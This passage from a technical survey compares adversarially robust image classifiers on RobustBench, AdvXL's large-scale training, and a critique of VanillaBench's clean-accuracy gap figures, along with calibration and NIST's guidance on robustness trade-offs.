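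Image resolution affects the rankings. Singh and colleagues' largest network, a ConvNeXt-L, has 57.7% robust accuracy at 224 pixels and 59.4% at 320. That 1.7-point difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifth entries on RobustBench.

### The leaders on RobustBench

In May 2026, the ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues publish with the Model Zoo included these networks:

| Row | Network | Clean | Robust (4/255) |
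|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, MIMIR training | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 30 | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Swin-L is a large transformer that compares image patches within small windows. MIMIR is a training method based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns from images with parts hidden.

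*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust networks with standard ones, lists the MeanSparse Swin-L at 62.12%, which would put it first. The table lists it at 58.92%, lower than the same Swin-L without MeanSparse, the reversal already seen on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. MIMIR therefore ranks first.

Its lead over row 2 is 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images. The choice of test images can change the measured accuracy by much more. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed a robust accuracy of 62.3% for the Swin-L in row 2 on a different sample of 1,000 validation images, 2.7 points above its RobustBench figure. Comparisons within the table are safer because every network was tested on the same 5,000 images, but a six-image difference is too small to show that one training method is better than another.

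MixedNUTS gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy over its robust half, the Swin-L in row 2, and loses 1.1 points of robust accuracy.

### AdvXL

In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ViT with about a billion parameters, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. This result is far above every entry in the table, which does not include it. Their method, AdvXL, splits adversarial training into a long, light phase and a short, intensive one.

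In the first phase, the network trains on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a single attack step. A ViT with 16-by-16-pixel patches then processes 49 patches per image instead of 196, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. In the second phase, the network trains briefly on full-size images with three attack steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the design on a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet and measured robustness with 20-step PGD. Training on full-size pictures throughout gave 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy, while shrinking them in the first phase gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of each picture instead of shrinking it saved as much computation but gave only 67.3% and 46.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first phase doubled that phase's computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the second phase, robust accuracy was only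 39.3%.

The savings let Wang, Li and colleagues train on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The pictures have no class labels, so the training uses their captions and relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption are close together. The researchers kept a trained text network fixed and trained the image network to match each attacked picture to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch.

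The largest network processed 5.12 billion pictures at 84 pixels, 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. This took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, 12 times as many as the Swin-L in row 2 but fewer than the CIFAR-10 record of Bartoldson and colleagues, which took more than 10²¹. Training on all 5.12 billion pictures at full size with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as many operations.

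The 71.0% is not comparable with the scores of networks trained on ImageNet alone. AdvXL had about a thousand times as many training pictures, and its network is five times as large as the Swin-L. The text network had also learned from web data. The final phase at 336 pixels probably helped too. The second-largest network, a ViT-H, scored 68.2% without that phase under PGD and 69.8% with it under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger attack.

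Data and longer training seem to account for most of the lead. Trained on ImageNet alone, the ViT-H had 76.5% clean accuracy and 54.9% robust accuracy under PGD, barely above the 54.7% robust accuracy of a ViT-L. With DataComp-1B and 20 times as many images in the first phase, a ViT-H reached 83.3% clean and 68.2% robust accuracy. More varied data helped even when the length of training stayed the same. Adding ImageNet-21k (about 13 million images) raised the ViT-L's clean accuracy by 1.0 point and its robust accuracy by 1.4 points.

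The amount of data also changes which architecture is most robust. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B was 1.7 points more robust than a ViT-B. With 400 million extra web images, a ViT-L was 3.7 points more robust than a ConvNeXt-L.

### More data without adversarial training

Some researchers hope that networks trained on enough ordinary images will become robust without any attacks in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It used six kinds of altered images, including random colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the photograph, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic versions of the same objects. For each kind, it measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network got wrong after the change.

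Across the 36 networks, ten times as much data went with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But large networks usually train on large datasets, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a formula with both:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

For networks of the same size, ten times as much data lowers the rate by less than half a percentage point. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, has the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two networks trained on about 155 times as many images did nearly as well.

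These results are only weak evidence of robustness as RobustBench measures it. None of the six kinds of change uses the network's gradient or searches for the worst case, so the study is closer to the corruption tables than to AutoAttack. A standard ResNet-50 got about half of the altered pictures right in this study, but it gets none right under AutoAttack at 4/255. Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing gradient-based attacks next.

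ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on pictures covered with geometric patterns became robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles but not to new colours.

### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning takes a network trained on one task and trains it further on another, usually with fewer images. Croce and colleagues list it among the uses of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness, citing Salman and colleagues' 2020 paper *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* The paper's strongest ℓ∞ network on RobustBench, a WideResNet-50-2, has 68.46% clean accuracy and 38.14% robust accuracy.

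Singh and colleagues tested whether robustness itself carries over. They took the ConvNeXt-B that had trained at 8/255 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on three smaller datasets:

| New dataset | Clean | Robust (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.55% | 58.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.83% | 34.24% |
| Flowers-102 | 83.98% | 54.77% |

On CIFAR-10, the network matches the 58.09% robust accuracy of the best RobustBench entry trained without additional images, and its clean accuracy is 7.5 points higher. Training on ImageNet photographs thus improved clean accuracy on a different dataset, as Carmon and colleagues' added photographs did. On CIFAR-100, the network nearly matches the top entry's clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 8.4 points lower. The experiment compared robust networks only with each other, so it can't show whether a robust network is a better starting point than a standard one.

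The networks are also useful for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture. Singh and colleagues report that using them as a starting point produced the most robust segmentation networks of the time.

### Do robust networks classify as people do?

There is some evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which altering pictures to change a robust network's output also changed what people saw. Other experiments found matching effects in the visual cortex of monkeys. In their own 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues tested the stronger claim that robust networks place category boundaries where people do.

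They used four networks trained at 4/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose two of the networks and two of eight classes, such as lion and race car.
2. Search the pictures that BigGAN, an image generator, can produce for one that the first network confidently calls a lion and the second a race car. The search uses only the networks' outputs, so masked gradients can't mislead it.
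3. Repeat this for all six pairs of networks and all 56 ordered pairs of classes, and keep three pictures for each combination, 1,008 in all.
4. Show each picture to ten people, who choose one of the two labels and rate their confidence. Sixty people took part.

The majority vote of nine viewers predicted the tenth's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. This was also true for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

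The design forces part of this result. The two networks always give opposite answers, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them, and average agreement over the four networks has to be about 50%. A single network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. In simulations where people's answers followed one network's predictions, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement, far above any of the real networks.

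The results on pictures designed to make other networks disagree don't have this problem. On those pictures, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues tested another 17 robust networks from RobustBench that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

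The study included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does, since people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network gave different answers. Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the adversarial training objective, which constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs. The generated pictures were not limited to that range.

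## VanillaBench: measuring the loss of clean accuracy

The most robust ImageNet network on RobustBench classifies 78.62% of clean photographs correctly. Judging how much accuracy it lost in becoming robust requires a standard network's score, but the tables give little to compare it with. The CIFAR-10 table has one standard network, in its last row, and the CIFAR-100 table has none. In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 entries from four RobustBench tables with standard networks. The average entry's clean accuracy was 8 to 29 points below that of the best standard network, depending on the table. Those figures overstate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, partly because the best standard networks learned from far more data.

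### The reference networks

Bunzel's measure is a subtraction:

gap = clean accuracy of the robust network − accuracy of a standard reference network

A negative gap means that the robust network is less accurate. Row 1 of the CIFAR-10 table has 93.68% clean accuracy, so against a reference of 99.50% its gap is −5.82 points. The result depends entirely on the reference, and Bunzel uses several:

- The best, the median and the top-ten median of the results on Papers with Code, a website that ranks published results. Bunzel calculates each of them twice, with and without entries that used extra training data.
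- The best result published by the year in which the robust network appeared.
- The accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture, or with a similar one if nobody has published a figure for the same one.

These are the average gaps, in percentage points:

| RobustBench table | Entries | Mean clean accuracy | Best standard network | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same or similar architecture |
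|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 99.50% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 99.50% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 96.08% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 91.00% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

The ℓ2 table has the smallest gaps, which fits Bunzel's view that an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to measuring how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because it excludes the advantage of better network designs.

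### The top ten and the trend by year

The averages give an outdated method from 2019 the same weight as the current leader, so Bunzel also looked at the ten most robust networks in each table. Their mean clean accuracy is 93.65% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ (5.85 points below the best standard network), 93.80% under ℓ2 (5.70 points below), 74.87% on CIFAR-100 (21.21 points below) and 77.94% on ImageNet (13.06 points below). On ImageNet, their mean is only 4.56 points below the median standard network, because the standard networks there range from 38.1% to 91.0%.

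On CIFAR-100, three of the ten are mixes, which get part of their clean accuracy from a standard network. Without them, the mean clean accuracy falls to 71.5% and the gap to the best standard network grows to 24.6 points.

The next table sets the mean clean accuracy of each year's robust networks against the best standard result up to that year:

| Year | CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞), robust mean | Gap | ImageNet, robust mean | Gap |
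|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | −6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99% | −12.38 | 62.56% | −24.98 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | −14.94 | 60.25% | −29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | −11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50% | −12.00 | 72.64% | −18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16% | −6.34 | 75.88% | −15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | −8.08 | 77.35% | −13.65 |

The ImageNet gap has halved since 2020. The CIFAR-10 column is harder to interpret. Its 2018 row contains only one network, from Mądry and colleagues. The standard result for that year, 93.57%, is too low, since Bunzel's own list of architectures gives 96.00% for a WideResNet-28-10 from a 2016 paper. The Papers with Code list for CIFAR-10 has only about 20 entries, so a single missing result can shift the reference by several points.

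The drop from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean methods got worse. All four networks from 2023 trained on at least 10 million generated images. Of the ten from 2024, three used no added images and scored between 85.31% and 86.54%, while the other seven averaged 93.7%.

### Problems with the comparison

The "best" references are the weakest part of the study. Removing the entries that used extra data should lower them, but they do not change in any of the four tables. On ImageNet the best result belongs to CoCa, a Google model that learned from billions of images and captions outside ImageNet, so the filter clearly failed there. On CIFAR-10 the 2019 record belonged to BiT-L, which Google first trained on 300 million other photographs, and the 99.50% from 2020 probably relies on outside data too. A gap to these networks therefore reflects data and scale as well as adversarial training.

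For the architecture comparison, Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 entries, but 94 of these references are substitutes. The reference for the WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, for example, is the 95.34% clean accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8. That is probably too low for a WideResNet-70-16, since the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.00%.

On CIFAR-100 the substitute is wrong. Bunzel gives a gap of −20.21 points for the MeanSparse network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy. This implies a reference of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8. The same mistake would explain the largest gap, −34.48 points, which is the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of another WideResNet-70-16 in RobustBench's table. Nine CIFAR-100 entries use this architecture, alone or in a mix. If Bunzel compared all nine with 95.34%, replacing that figure with the 80.75%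 of a WideResNet-28-10 reduces the average gap from 17.47 to about 14.0 points. The ten CIFAR-100 entries with an exact match have nearly the same average gap, 13.96 points.

The study's most reliable figures come from the exact matches, where clean accuracy falls by an average of 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 4.04 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

Some entries don't belong in the averages. The largest gap on CIFAR-10, −54.77 points, comes from the small network in row 92 of RobustBench's table, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained for provable robustness. Without it, the average gap to the best standard network shrinks from 12.01 to 11.57 points. Rows 95 to 98 are failed defences that classify at most 1.35% of images correctly under attack. Their clean accuracy averages 91.2%, so including them makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is.

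VanillaBench also seems to include an undefended network. Bunzel reports one ImageNet entry that beats its own standard reference by 0.39 points. RobustBench lists its standard ResNet-50 at 76.52% on its sample of 5,000 images, exactly 0.39 points above the 76.13% that torchvision, the software library Bunzel used for ImageNet references, lists for the same network on the full validation set.

Bunzel misattributes two results. The text credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap to the best standard network on CIFAR-10, −4.27 points, but that figure belongs to the adaptive-smoothing entry, which has 95.23% clean accuracy. MixedNUTS has 95.19% and a gap of −4.31. On ImageNet, the text says Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B comes within 1.02 points of the median standard network, but the entry that does is MixedNUTS, with 81.48% clean accuracy. Some figure captions also contradict the results. One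 says every robust CIFAR-10 network has less than 64% clean accuracy, although the mean is 87.49%.

Bunzel ranks networks by their AutoAttack score instead of their best known robust accuracy, so the MeanSparse network comes first on CIFAR-10 and the network in row 1 comes second. This barely changes the gap, because the two networks differ by only 0.08 points in clean accuracy. The same ranking also puts the Stable Neural ODE in the top ten. With RobustBench's corrected order, the top ten's mean clean accuracy would be 93.52% instead of 93.65%.

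Bunzel proposes training standard versions of the architectures that lack a published figure and testing all networks in the same way. For the leading networks, the standard version should also be trained on the same added images. Nobody has published that comparison for row 1, so its loss of clean accuracy is uncertain. The loss is 1.1 points when measured against RobustBench's much smaller standard model.

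### How many images must be attacked?

Bunzel argues that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as insurance against attacks but find a model with a loss of 10 unusable. How much insurance is worth buying depends on how often attacks happen. A robust network makes more mistakes on clean images and fewer on attacked ones, so at some share of attacked images the two kinds of network make equally many mistakes:

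break-even share = loss / (loss + gain)

Here the loss is the standard network's clean accuracy minus the robust network's, and the gain is the robust network's accuracy under attack minus the standard network's. For row 1 on CIFAR-10, compared with RobustBench's standard model, the loss is 94.78 − 93.68 = 1.10 points and the gain is 73.71 − 0 = 73.71 points. The break-even share is 1.10 / (1.10 + 73.71), or about 1.5%.

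Counting mistakes gives the same answer. If 147 of 10,000 images are attacked, the standard network misclassifies about 514 of the clean images and all 147 attacked ones, 661 in total. The robust network misclassifies about 623 clean images and 39 attacked ones, also about 661 in total. Without attacks, the standard network would make 522 mistakes and the robust one 632.

| Robust network (clean / robust) | Standard network | Loss | Gain | Break-even share |
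|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, row 1 (93.68% / 73.71%) | RobustBench's, 94.78% | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, row 1 (93.68% / 73.71%) | Best, 99.50% | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues (87.14% / 44.04%) | RobustBench's, 94.78% | 7.64 | 44.04 | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-100, row 1 (75.22% / 42.66%) | WideResNet-28-10, 80.75% | 5.53 | 42.66 | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, row 1 (75.22% / 42.66%) | Best, 96.08% | 20.86 | 42.66 | 32.8% |
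| ImageNet, row 1 (78.62% / 59.68%) | Best, 91.00% | 12.38 | 59.68 | 17.2% |

Against the same standard model, the break-even share of attacked images fell from 14.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 1.5% for the network in row 1. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network would be a better choice than the best standard one only if attacks were expected on at least about a third of all images.

The calculation assumes that a standard network misclassifies every attacked image. RobustBench measured this for its own standard model, and Bai and colleagues found it for their ResNet-152 on both CIFAR datasets. For the other standard networks in the table, the assumption is a guess, but probably correct. Against a weaker attacker who doesn't know the network's weights, a standard network would get some images right, and the break-even share would usually be higher.

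It also assumes that all mistakes do equal harm. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the gain counts ten times as much, and the 32.8% share falls to 4.7%. This weighting might suit a bank that checks identity documents, but there is little reason to use it for software that sorts holiday photos.

Finally, the calculation treats attacked images as a random sample, but real attackers choose which images to submit. Someone who wants to get any one forbidden picture past a filter can try many and submit one that the robust network misclassifies. The network in row 1 misclassifies 26% of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Against such an attacker, the robust network's gain can fall to almost zero.

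Figures on how often attacks happen are rare. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes one from Apruzzese and colleagues. They examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial examples. That share, 2.2%, is above the lowest break-even share in the table. But the detector was unsure about all of these samples, so the share among all pages was probably lower. The attackers had also cropped, masked or blurred pictures instead of calculating tiny changes to every pixel. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't predict how well a network would classify such pictures.

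In many applications, a robust network may not be the best protection. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that, for machine learning in general, current defences are expensive and reduce accuracy, and that other design choices may avoid the risk without these drawbacks. Limiting who can submit images would be an obvious candidate.

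### Confidence, unfamiliar images and uneven classes

Properties other than clean accuracy can also suffer. In 2021, Croce and colleagues looked for such side effects in the Model Zoo's networks, mostly those trained on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

One is poor calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. To measure this, researchers sort the test images into groups by the network's confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the accuracy:

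calibration error = Σ over groups of (share of images in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

The robust networks had an average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network, and one of them reached 70%. Most were underconfident. For example, a network that is right on 85 of 100 images but gives each answer a probability of only 60% has an error of 25 points. A system that uses such a network and passes all doubtful cases to a person would send far too many.

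The network's owner can easily repair much of this by dividing all scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. The owner chooses the constant on held-out images. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the top class has a probability of 0.867. A temperature of 0.5 turns the scores into 10, 6 and 2 and raises that probability to 0.982. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Rescaling greatly reduced the difference in calibration between robust and standard networks, but did not remove it. Networks trained under ℓ2 were sometimes better calibrated than the standard one before rescaling, but lost this advantage afterwards.

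Adversarial training can also make networks worse at noticing images that belong to none of their classes. Croce and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 networks pictures from CIFAR-100, house numbers and photographs of textures, and tested whether the networks were less confident on these than on CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained under ℓ∞ did worse than standard networks on this test, and extra training data helped standard networks more than robust ones. Networks trained under ℓ2 were about as good as standard ones, and one that Augustin and colleagues had trained both to be robust and to notice such images was better.

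The third finding is that accuracy under attack varies widely from one CIFAR-10 class to another. The deer class does especially badly under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. Croce and colleagues measured this unevenness as the standard deviation of the classes' robust accuracies divided by their average, and found that it falls steadily as robust accuracy rises. Part of that fall comes from dividing by the average. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the average rises from 50% to 60%, the measure drops from 0.30 to 0.25, even though the classes' accuracies are as spread out as before. MART produced noticeably more unevenness than other methods with similar robust accuracy.

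Croce and colleagues also expected robust networks to reveal more about their training images, as earlier work had found for adversarially trained networks. They tested how well an attacker could tell from a network's confidence whether an image had been in its training set. The results varied widely, and some robust networks revealed less than the standard one. How much a network revealed depended mostly on how much better it did on training images than on test images, so methods that reduce robust overfitting should also reduce this leakage.

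All these measurements predate the large networks trained on tens of millions of generated images, and the results may not hold for them.

### NIST's position

NIST published a draft of its next taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, AI programs that take actions on their own, and on ways to counter them. The announcement does not mention adversarial training or the resulting loss of clean accuracy. The 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

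In that edition, NIST names adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have remained effective against adversarial examples, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification. It warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and requires a lot of computation. It also calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent", though researchers still dispute whether it is.

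NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on that dispute. It says that organisations may have to accept a trade-off and decide which property matters more for their use. It also recommends plotting models by both properties and discarding every model that another one beats on one without being worse on the other. Applied to the 99 rows of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, with the best known robust accuracies, this rule leaves three networks:

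| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The standard model is also eliminated, because both mixes have higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the top row, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing again remain. Wu and colleagues' large transformer, which is not in the table, would eliminate all three on CIFAR-10 but only the top row on CIFAR-100. The best standard networks would join both lists if they were added, because no robust model matches their clean accuracy.
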